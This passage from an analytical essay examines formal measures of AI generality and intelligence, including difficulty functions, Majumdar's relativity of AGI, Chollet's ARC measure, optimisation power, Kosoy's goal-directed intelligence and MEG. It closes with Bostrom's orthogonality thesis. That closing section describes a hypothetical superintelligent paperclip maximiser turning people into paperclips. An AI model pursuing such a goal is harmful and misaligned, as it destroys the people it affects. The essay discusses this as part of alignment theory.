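Dhar and colleagues add a theorem meant to show that testing on more tasks greatly improves estimates of performance on new ones. They put the error at about 1/√(nm) for n tasks and m questions per task, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the bound they derive is 1/√m + 1/√n. With 25 tasks and 10,000 questions on each, the first formula gives 0.002 and the second gives 0.21. Asking more questions per task doesn't reduce the 1/√n term, which depends only on the number of tasks sampled.

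### What the difficulty function decides

The main objection to measuring capability and generality separately is that the results depend on the choice of difficulty function, much as the Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of universal machine. Any agent that either passes or fails each task is perfectly general under a difficulty function that puts every task it solves below 5 and every other task above 5. Even a chess program could be certified as perfectly general this way. The measures are therefore only as well justified as the choice of difficulty function.

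A task's difficulty could be measured by the share of people who fail it, the length of the shortest program that solves it, or the search effort needed to find a solution. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured search effort for the letter series using Levin's Kt, which adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of its running time. A short program that runs for a very long time therefore also counts as hard to find and use. These measures can rank the same tasks quite differently.

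| Task | People who fail | Program length | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 20-digit numbers mentally | Almost all | Short | Low |
| Finding a 40-bit password by trial and error | Almost all | Short | Moderate |
| Telling cats from dogs in photographs | Almost none | Long | High |

Suppose a program can multiply and try passwords but can't recognise animals. It is perfectly general on these three tasks if difficulty means program length or search effort, but as far from general as possible if difficulty means how often humans fail, because it then solves the two hard tasks and fails the easy one.

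The iris data show the same effect in practice. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first measured a flower's difficulty as the proportion of its ten most similar neighbours that belong to another species. On that measure, a neural network was the most capable classifier and a type of decision tree the most general. They then measured difficulty as the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. With the same classifiers and the same 150 flowers, a linear discriminant (a simple statistical method) now ranked first for capability and a support vector machine first for generality.

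Even if everyone agrees on the order of tasks by difficulty, the ranking of agents can depend on the scale used to measure difficulty. Suppose search effort runs from 0 to 10 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of search steps, so one could equally well measure difficulty in steps, as 2^h − 1 for a task of h bits. (Subtracting 1 makes both scales start at zero.) All four agents in the next table have a capability of 5 when difficulty is measured in bits.

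| Agent solves | Spread in bits | Capability in steps | Spread in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 bits | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 511.5 | 511.5 |
| Everything up to 6 bits, except from 1 to 2 | 2.83 | 61 | 15.5 |
| Everything up to 4 bits, and from 7 to 8 | 2.45 | 143 | 169 |

When difficulty is measured in steps, the agent that solves half the tasks is more than 16 times as capable as the one that solves everything up to 5 bits. The last two agents swap ranks on generality. For an agent with a single gap, the squared spread is twice the width of the gap times the width of the range it solves beyond the gap, and measuring in steps stretches the last agent's gap far more than the other's. The two agents also swap ranks on normalised generality.

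Capability is therefore a weighted average that gives equal weight to every unit of difficulty, and the scale determines how many units separate one task from another. An agent whose curve is never below another's has at least as much capability on any scale that keeps the tasks in order. If the curves cross, stretching the right part of the scale can put either agent ahead. Stretching the scale doesn't affect perfect generality, because an agent that solves every task up to a certain one and none beyond it does so on every scale that keeps the tasks in order.

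Measuring difficulty by human failure rates has the same problem. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues use a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a question of level l, so level 2 means one in ten and level 5 means one in 10,000. Between levels 1 and 5, an agent that solves everything up to level 2 has a capability of 1, and one that solves half the questions at every level has a capability of 2. If the scale is instead the share of people who fail, the ranking reverses, with the first agent at 0.9 and the second at about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues want a question at level 6 to demand twice as much as one at level 3, but this is a convention, though a convenient one, since their rule also implies that only a thousandth as many people can solve the level 6 question.

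One can also estimate difficulty from AI models' results, as *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) does. The paper warns that a task's difficulty could change as models improve. A model's measured capability might then fall because someone else released a better model.

Program length as a measure of difficulty doesn't depend on a population, but it does depend on the choice of universal machine. That choice matters less here than in the Legg–Hutter score, at least for perfectly general agents. Suppose an agent solves every task up to 1,000 bits and none beyond, and switching machines changes program lengths by at most 100 bits. Its capability on the new machine must be between 900 and 1,100, whereas the weight of an environment in the Legg–Hutter score could change by a factor of 10^30. This bound doesn't hold for an agent with an uneven record, because switching machines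 can move the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails to different difficulty levels.

A defender of the measures could choose the difficulty function that best predicts success on new tasks. Results on language models so far favor scales based on human difficulty, but these models learn mostly from human writing, so human difficulty may predict their success better than it would predict that of other machines. A direct test would compare how well human failure rates and search effort predict the same agents' successes, and would include some agents that had never learned from people.

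## General relative to which tasks and what resources

Every measure so far has depended on something besides the agent, such as a universal machine, a set of weights or a difficulty function. Perhaps an agent is general only relative to such a choice, just as a person is tall only relative to a group. A height of 150 centimetres is tall for a ten-year-old and short for an adult, but that doesn't make tallness unreal.

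However, changing the comparison group never changes which of two children is taller, while changing the tasks can change which of two agents does better. "Fit" is therefore a closer parallel than "tall". A sprinter beats a marathon runner in a short race but loses in a long one, so we have to specify the distance to make a definite claim about which of them is fitter.

### Four things to specify

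*The Relativity of AGI*, published by Angshul Majumdar in January 2026, turns this idea into a formal definition. Whether an agent is an AGI depends on four things:

- The *task family* is the set of tasks that could come up.
- The *task distribution* gives the probability of each task.
- The *performance measure* gives the agent a score on each task, usually between 0 and 1.
- The *resource budget* limits computation, memory, samples, time and the use of outside tools.

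The central condition is *breadth*. The agent must reach a required score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the maximum allowed failure rate. For example, if the required score is 0.7 and δ is 5 percent, an agent that reaches 0.7 on 97 percent of tasks has breadth, whether it scores 0.69 or 0 on the others.

Majumdar adds eight more conditions. The agent must learn new tasks from limited interaction, benefit from practice on earlier tasks, combine its skills, cope with small changes to a task, pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and usually respect constraints. The conditions on practice and tools each require the agent's average score to rise by some fixed amount. An agent that scores 1 on every task from the start has no room to improve, so it isn't an AGI by this definition. That is presumably an oversight, and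 it doesn't affect the arguments about breadth.

The resources an agent is given can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose one agent answers from memory and gets 60 percent of questions right however long it has. Another searches for answers and gets 20 percent right in a minute and 90 percent in an hour. Which agent is better depends on the time limit. Similarly, MC-AIXI came first in Legg and Veness's longest test but not in their shorter ones.

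Majumdar concludes that "A is AGI" has no definite meaning unless the speaker specifies a task distribution or a limited class of distributions. Allowing a class makes the definition more useful because one agent can outrank another under every distribution in the class. For example, suppose agent A scores 0.9 on law, 0.8 on chemistry and 0.5 on plumbing, while agent B scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. A has the higher average whenever plumbing makes up less than half of the tasks, so people who accept that limit can agree that A ranks higher even if they disagree about the exact proportions.

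If the class of distributions contains every distribution over a finite task family, the average an agent can guarantee is its score on its worst task, because one of the distributions consists of that task alone. This rules out only agents that do badly on some task, not, as Majumdar concludes, every notion of AGI that doesn't depend on the distribution. For example, a calculator that correctly adds any two eight-digit numbers does so under every distribution over such sums.

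### How small a shift can do damage

Majumdar also argues that breadth is fragile. Suppose we pick any task that the agent fails, and change the distribution so that it draws this task with probability η and otherwise draws from the old distribution. If η is larger than δ, the agent now fails too often. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks, is at most η.

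*The Relativity of AGI* claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts can destroy breadth, but the proof needs a shift larger than δ. How large a shift an agent can withstand depends on how far its failure rate is below the rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates a failure rate of 5 percent and the agent fails 2 percent of tasks, a shift of up to 3 percentage points can't destroy its breadth, because it adds at most 3 points to the failure rate. Only an agent that fails exactly 5 percent of tasks can lose its breadth to an arbitrarily small shift.

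Rankings are also fairly stable when the task weights change slightly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1 percentage point of weight between tasks changes the gap between two agents' averages by at most 0.02. An agent that leads by 0.1 stays ahead if less than 5 percentage points of weight move. Legg–Hutter rankings are far less stable under a change of universal machine.

A related theorem concerns robustness, the condition about small changes to a task. According to the theorem, an agent isn't robust if some permitted change noticeably lowers its score on a set of tasks with positive probability, however small. The proof doesn't account for the failure rate that the condition tolerates. If rephrasing the questions noticeably lowers an agent's score on 1 percent of tasks, and the condition tolerates failure on 5 percent, the agent still meets it.

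But real shifts are often large. Suppose a company tests an agent on 100 subjects in equal proportions and then uses it for only one. That is a shift of 99 percentage points, and the average score is little guide to how well the agent will do. Someone who wants an agent to fail can also search for a task it fails at and set that task every time.

### What undecidability rules out

Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can certify which agents are AGIs. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

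The usual proof starts from the halting problem. For any program P, we can build an agent that first runs P. If P stops, the agent then acts like a known AGI. If P never stops, the agent never acts. A perfect certifier could distinguish these two cases, so it could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

But this agent could spend unlimited time on P, and Majumdar's definition covers only agents that stay within a fixed budget. If the budget is a million steps per task, a certifier can run the agent for a million steps and check the result. It can do this for every task in a finite family. If the family is infinite but its probabilities are computable, the certifier can test enough tasks to cover 99.99 percent of the distribution, which determines the failure rate to within 0.01 percentage points. By covering more of the distribution,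 it can eventually determine whether the agent's failure rate is above or below the tolerated rate, unless the two are exactly equal. This assumes that it can calculate each score exactly. The procedure might take longer than the age of the universe, but it shows that Rice's theorem doesn't make breadth undecidable under a fixed budget. Conditions that cover infinitely many changes to each task could still be undecidable.

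Even without a budget, the theorem would rule out only a certifier that is right about every possible agent. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although no method works for all programs. Majumdar infers that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it requires an agent to certify that its successor is an AGI. But an agent could test its successor on a sample of tasks, or prove something about that one program, without a certifier that works for every agent.

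### What a sample can establish

People test AI systems on samples of tasks. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5 percent, and an agent passes all 59 tasks drawn independently from the distribution. An agent with a failure rate of 5 percent or more would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 59. Failure rates near the limit require larger samples. Distinguishing a failure rate of 4 percent from one of 6 percent takes about 1,300 tasks if the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. Distinguishing 4.9 percent from 5.1 percent takes about 130,000.

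Majumdar has a theorem that a tester does no better than a coin toss in the worst case, whatever the decision rule and however many tasks are sampled. This is true of borderline cases, since two failure rates on opposite sides of the limit can be too close for the sample to separate. But the published proof compares two distributions that need not be close. One of them includes an extra task that the agent fails, and this task is drawn with probability greater than δ. If that probability is 10 percent, the chance that the task never appears in 100 draws is about 0.003 percent, so the tester can easily tell the two distributions apart.

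Majumdar also considers agents that adapt to the tasks they practise on, and may therefore do better on those than on new ones. The expected gap is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the information that the adapted agent holds about them. With 10,000 tasks and 50 nats of information (about 72 bits), the gap is at most 0.1. The formula implies that good results on the practice tasks are better evidence of broad ability when I is small, because an agent that holds little information about those tasks can't have memorised them. Majumdar concludes instead that a small I makes such results weak evidence.

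All of this applies only to the distribution that the sample comes from. An agent's answers to a thousand questions about law are little evidence about how well it can do plumbing, and no sample can determine how much weight plumbing should have in a measure of general intelligence.

### What the agent started with

A resource budget limits what an agent uses during a test, but not the knowledge it brings to the test. Such knowledge is central to how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He argues that designers can reach any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough data, so we can infer little from skill alone about how well a system learns.

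For each task, Chollet's formula divides *generalisation difficulty*, which is how far the test goes beyond the practice material, by the sum of the system's *priors* and *experience*. Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is what it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The other has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The formula then takes a weighted average over the tasks in the scope.

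Chollet's measure of intelligence depends on which tasks are in scope, how much weight each one gets and what level of skill counts as success. It also depends on the choice of universal machine, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. This choice often has little effect on priors, which are measured as a proportion of the solution's complexity, so a change of 1,000 bits makes little difference if the solution is a million bits long.

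Chollet created the ARC benchmark to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. Results should include the resources used, because a model's score can depend on them. In December 2024, Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 percent on one set of puzzles within the benchmark's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had also trained the model on the benchmark's public training puzzles, which would lower its measured intelligence under Chollet's formula.

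LeCun takes a similar but stricter view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he holds that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without any prior training, not in accumulated knowledge and skills. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can do better than guessing unless it starts with some bias. Chollet's formula allows priors but gives a lower score to a system that needs more of them to reach the same skill.

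The same disagreement affects claims that AGI has arrived. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or soon would, when it released its Astra model in September 2026. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power for a simple query. The two could agree on every fact about a model's performance and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of tasks it can do and Bach is judging the resources it needs.

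### Are human beings general?

In February 2026, LeCun developed his remark that human intelligence is highly specialised into a full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They accept that people are remarkably good at learning, but argue that this ability is limited to the range of tasks evolution prepared them for. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever and represents the peak of human adaptation to the game, yet programs that aren't especially hard to write can beat him easily.

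This shows that people are less capable than machines at chess, but it is weak evidence about how wide a range of things people can learn. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Hassabis gave LeCun a similar answer. In posts that The Decoder quotes, he found it amazing that people with brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering" invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

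Echolocation, another of Goldfeder and colleagues' examples, is better evidence that the range of human abilities is limited, because some animals do it well and people don't. But people can build sonar, and whether that counts as a human ability depends on whether the allowed resources include tools.

They also argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the unimaginably vast space of possible functions. This is true. For example, an arbitrary function that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes 2^100 (about 10^30) bits to store, far more than any computer can hold. But every finite system has this limit, so it doesn't explain why a person seems more general than a chess program. Almost all of these functions also have no description much shorter than the full list of their answers, so nobody could even set them as tasks.

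Hassabis argues that a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable because brains and AI foundation models are, in his words, "approximate Turing Machines". Goldfeder and colleagues also attribute this argument to Elon Musk, but Musk posted only "Demis is right".

The theoretical claim conflates the ability to carry out a computation with the ability to learn which computation to carry out. A Turing machine can carry out any computation once it has the right program, and so can a person with unlimited paper and patience. Learning requires finding the program from data, and Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern, however much data it gets. So if a brain is computable, it can't learn every computable pattern on its own, although it could follow instructions from someone who already knew the pattern.

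Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious. They don't use Putnam's argument. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. Hassabis had already accepted that practical systems must specialise to some degree, so much of the dispute disappears once the tasks and resources are specified.

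| Claim about people | Tasks | Resources | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can carry out any program | Everything computable | Unlimited time and paper | Yes |
| They can learn any pattern from data | Everything computable | Unlimited time, memory and data | No, if brains are computable |
| They can learn most functions of 100 inputs | All such functions, weighted equally | One lifetime | No, and neither can any machine |
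| They can learn a wider range of skills than chimpanzees | Crafts, sciences, games and the like | One lifetime | Yes |

LeCun's side could reply that the tasks in the last row favour people. Goldfeder and colleagues make this objection to human-centred definitions, which they say define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. A list of tasks that favoured chimpanzees, such as climbing and remembering where fruit grows, would narrow the gap. But chimpanzees can't learn algebra or welding, and evolution didn't prepare people for either. A relative claim like this is informative even if it depends on the list of tasks.

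People ordinarily call something general if it covers a wide range within some domain, as a general store does without selling everything. Goldfeder and colleagues use a stricter standard, holding that a definition restricted to some subset of tasks "can not truly be said to be general". It is more useful to ask which domain a definition covers and how wide a range within it.

### Does specialisation win?

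Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised AI will outperform general AI. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They combine this argument with the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over equally weighted problems and does not involve energy.

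The energy argument assumes that a general system has to divide its effort in advance. A system that can learn new tasks when they arise need not put effort into tasks that never arise. The argument also leaves out what tasks have in common. Suppose learning to read takes 10 units of effort, and each of 20 subjects then takes one more. A generalist can learn all 20 with 30 units, whereas 20 specialists need 11 each, or 220 in total.

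Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, but they make it hard to answer by counting the success of some large models as evidence for specialisation because those models use only a subset of their parameters for each query. If every good general model counts as a collection of specialists, no result could favour generality.

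They doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained only to predict the structure of proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every other entry in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that had not yet been published. The contest shows how good a specialist can be, but because the other entries were also built to predict protein structures, it doesn't show that a generalist with the same resources would do worse.

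If one general-purpose model could both design proteins and control a robot, that would be evidence that generality is more practical than the energy argument suggests. It wouldn't show that the model matched the best specialist at either task.

A general-purpose model might also predict protein structures well by consulting AlphaFold. Whether its success would count as general ability depends on which tools it is allowed to use, as it does for humans using sonar. A fair test of specialisation would give a general and a specialised system the same data, computation and tools, and compare them on the specialised system's task.

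Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. This definition is at least as broad as many definitions of AGI, and it doesn't specify what makes a task useful. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. But suppose one system learns a skill from ten examples in a week, while another needs a million examples and takes an hour. Which one is faster depends on whether we count examples or time, so even a measure of adaptation speed has to specify which resource it counts.

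## Measuring an agent against its own goals

Whatever tasks, weights or difficulty scale these scores use, someone other than the agent decides what counts as success. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter note that success implies "some kind of objective, which we will call the goal". Their formula defines that goal through rewards from the environment, so a highly competent agent with a different goal can score badly.

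For example, suppose two environments, with weights 1/4 and 1/8, each contain gold and silver coins, and the reward is the share of the gold that an agent collects. Agent A goes after gold, agent B goes after silver, and a third agent wanders at random.

| Agent | Share of gold in each environment | Share of silver in each environment | Score when gold is rewarded | Score if silver were rewarded |
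|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| B | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.356 |
| Random | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

B is the best collector of the three, but it ranks below the agent that wanders at random. It may still rank lower across the full Legg–Hutter set, even though that set includes environments that reward silver, where B does well by coincidence. Suppose there are ten kinds of coin, each equally likely to be the rewarded one, and B picks up its usual share of silver and a tenth of the coins of every other kind. B would then average 0.185, while the random agent would still average 0.2. On a symmetric machine, where each environment has a twin with rewards and punishments swapped, B would score exactly 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

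Scoring an agent by the examiner's reward is fair if the agent is meant to be a tool. A defender of the score could argue that the examiner uses the reward to tell the agent what to do, so an agent that pursues something else deserves a low mark, as a brilliant essay on the wrong question would. But the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, makes sense only if one can assess an agent's intelligence without fixing its goal.

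### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) based on the agent's own ranking of outcomes. It uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. *Optimisation power* is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. An agent that achieves the best of eight outcomes has 3 bits of optimisation power, and one for which the fraction is 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

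The result depends on what counts as a separate outcome. If an agent wants a lamp to be on and turns it on, it has achieved one of two outcomes, which is 1 bit. If the lamp can shine in three colours and the agent doesn't care which, three of the four outcomes are equally good, and the agent gets only 0.42 bits. If we instead distinguish seven ways for the lamp to be off and only one for it to be on, the agent gets 3 bits. Similarly, an agent that wants to print the smallest whole number it can will print 0. It gets 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 bits if it allows twenty, although the task is no harder.

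Yudkowsky's definition also allows some outcomes to count for more than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests weighting them by a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. An agent then scores two bits if the default chance of doing at least as well was one in four. Splitting an outcome into equally good versions no longer changes the score, provided that the versions' probabilities add up to that of the original outcome.

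However, someone has to choose the default. A guard who keeps a door shut has 0.01 bits of optimisation power if the default is a colleague who would have taken over and kept it shut with probability 0.99. The same guard has 3.3 bits if the default is someone who presses buttons at random and keeps the door shut one time in ten. A commenter on the 2023 post argues that finding the right default is "the entire problem", because it amounts to working out what makes some goals harder than others. The score therefore depends on the default distribution, as the Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of universal machine.

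The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring utility from the worst outcome and calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The best one scores 0.58 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of −100 that can never happen, the best one scores 1.57 bits.

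Optimisation power measures success at one goal on one occasion. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million scores almost 24 bits. Averaging over all possible outcomes removes the credit for luck, and buying the ticket then scores less than two millionths of a bit. But the average still covers only one goal, and Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across domains.

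To apply the measure, we also need to know what the agent wants. Any series of 30 coin tosses would be a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that series. Yudkowsky argues that attributing a goal to something must improve our predictions enough to outweigh the complexity of describing the goal. Saying that a coin always wants to come up heads, for example, doesn't help us predict anything more than saying that it always comes up heads.

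### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy built the cost of describing a goal into the measure itself. To calculate an agent's *goal-directed intelligence*, g, pick a utility function U, which represents what the agent wants, and a prior ζ, which represents what it believes about its environment. Then find the cheapest policy that would do at least as well as the agent by the standard of U and ζ. For this choice,

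g = cost of that policy − cost of U − cost of ζ

and the agent gets credit for whichever U and ζ make g largest. The cost of a policy or utility function is the length of its program plus charges for time and memory. These charges grow with the logarithm of the amount used, so at a suitable price, doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. The cost of the prior is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference prior that favours simple environments. This divergence is a standard measure, in bits, of how far apart two probability distributions are.

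An agent has a high g if it solves a puzzle that is easy to state but hard to solve. If the utility function takes 100 bits to describe, the prior takes 50, and every policy that finds the solution takes at least 500, whether it stores the answer or searches for it, then an agent that solves the puzzle has a g of at least 350. An agent that follows an arbitrary list of 1,000 moves is optimal for the goal "follow this list", but describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the agent, so its g is around zero.

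If only program length counted, a short program could often imitate a very clever agent by following the instruction "find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs". Carrying out that instruction may take an astronomical amount of time, so Kosoy also penalized computation. Kosoy later noticed that length alone can also work, because no program can carry out the instruction with a prior like Solomonoff's.

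Kosoy intended the penalty on the prior to stop anyone from encoding the agent's behaviour in its beliefs, but as defined it seems too lenient. A version of the dogmatic prior could give the reference prior 1 percent of the weight and put the other 99 percent on an environment that gives a steady reward until the agent departs from the arbitrary list. Because the divergence is measured from the reference prior to the new one, the penalty is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the list is. With a discount factor of 0.99, any policy that does as well must copy more than 450 of the listed moves, which takes about 450 bits if each is a choice between two actions. An agent with no purpose could then have a g of several hundred. To prevent this, the penalty would have to include the bits needed to describe the list.

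Program length still depends on the choice of universal machine, but Kosoy argues that switching machines changes g by at most a constant. Two agents whose scores are far enough apart therefore keep their order when the machine changes, which the Legg–Hutter score does not guarantee. In the version that penalizes computation, the evaluator also has to choose how heavily to penalize time and memory use.

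With U and ζ fixed, g is essentially optimisation power applied to policies instead of outcomes, with a default weight that halves for each extra bit of cost. A broad prior can cover many environments, so g may reflect some generality, but it doesn't require any. An agent that solved only the puzzle above would still score 350 bits.

### Agents and devices

Before measuring how well something pursues its goals, one might ask whether it has any. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, answer with a probability, which they call subjective because it depends on the observer's models. One set of models consists of *devices*, rules that map inputs directly to outputs. The other consists of *agents*, each with a goal, that usually take the best action for it and sometimes slip. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

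probability of an agent = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent models give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models react to the triangle's last move and to whatever is in front of it, while each agent model has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. It once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough, and the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the route was hard to explain as a series of reactions.

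In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. When every agent model had to keep one goal throughout, a device was about a trillion times as likely as an agent. Orseau and colleagues then let the models switch goals occasionally, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. In lecture slides called *First-principles definitions of agents* (2023), Manuel Baltieri says it is unclear whether a different choice of goals or predictors would change the method's results. Because the triangle's movements were the same in both calculations, this run suggests that such a choice can reverse the results.

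Here the result depends on the choice of models and their weights instead of the choice of universal machine. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that uses a Solomonoff mixture of all computable devices, which depends on the universal machine again. One of those devices is an interpreter that reads a description of a goal and acts on it. If its program is 20 bits long, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a million to one. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but then everything may look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description, which is another choice the observer has to make.

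The result also doesn't measure skill, let alone generality, because a triangle that can only find the magenta balloon could still count as an agent with near certainty.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this probability with a degree of goal-directedness. An agent is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it is trying to maximise that function. In their running example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes to the side with cheese 80 percent of the time.

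The predictions come from policies that achieve a given level of success but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such a policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β stands for how rational the agent is. With β = 0 the agent acts at random, and with an infinite β it always takes the best action. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is then

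MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where p is the predicted probability of the action the agent takes and n is the number of actions available. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms in brackets, and u takes later choices into account.

If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best value of β for the mouse is ln 2. The policy then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average of ln p is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing would give −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one moving at random would score 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, because halving β cancels the effect.

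A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely it is that an agent's result was an accident. They mention that one could instead give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made between 10 and 90 percent of its moves at random. MEG fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose. In the second, every agent was optimal, but the researchers made the goal easier by adding squares that counted as success. MEG still fell, because doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. MEG stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function itself,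 because the agents had headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that behaviour better.

An agent's MEG score depends on the choice of variables rather than the choice of universal machine. If a utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, but a measure that also leaves out what the agent cares about may give it a misleadingly low score. The score also depends on the size of the task. Always finding the cheese behind one of 16 doors scores 2.77, four times as much as always picking the right door out of two.

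Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese, so the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, and trying to reach it looks the same as wandering at random. I don't think this counts against MEG, which gives a score of 0 if the mouse's choices make no difference to the result. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the mouse has none. It is harder to tell exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and in a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves. Swapping the cheese for another food could distinguish wanting any cheese from wanting an end to hunger, but someone has to think of these alternatives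 before testing them.

MEG measures how well one goal explains behaviour in one environment, so a thermostat could get the highest possible score. One could average MEG or optimisation power over many environments to capture generality, but that would again require choosing weights for the environments.

An average of that kind would still not show whether an agent could succeed at goals it doesn't have. Agent B might be just as good at collecting gold if it wanted to, but its behaviour around silver is only indirect evidence of that. To find out, someone would have to get B to pursue gold, for instance by offering silver in exchange. They would then be choosing B's tasks from outside, as Legg and Hutter do.

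## What alignment theory needs from a notion of generality

Arguments about the risks of advanced AI usually combine a claim about an agent's capability with a claim about its goals. They refer to "highly intelligent" or "superintelligent" agents, mostly without specifying a measure of intelligence. Different arguments require different measures, and some require much less than a general score.

### Any level of intelligence, any goal

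In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

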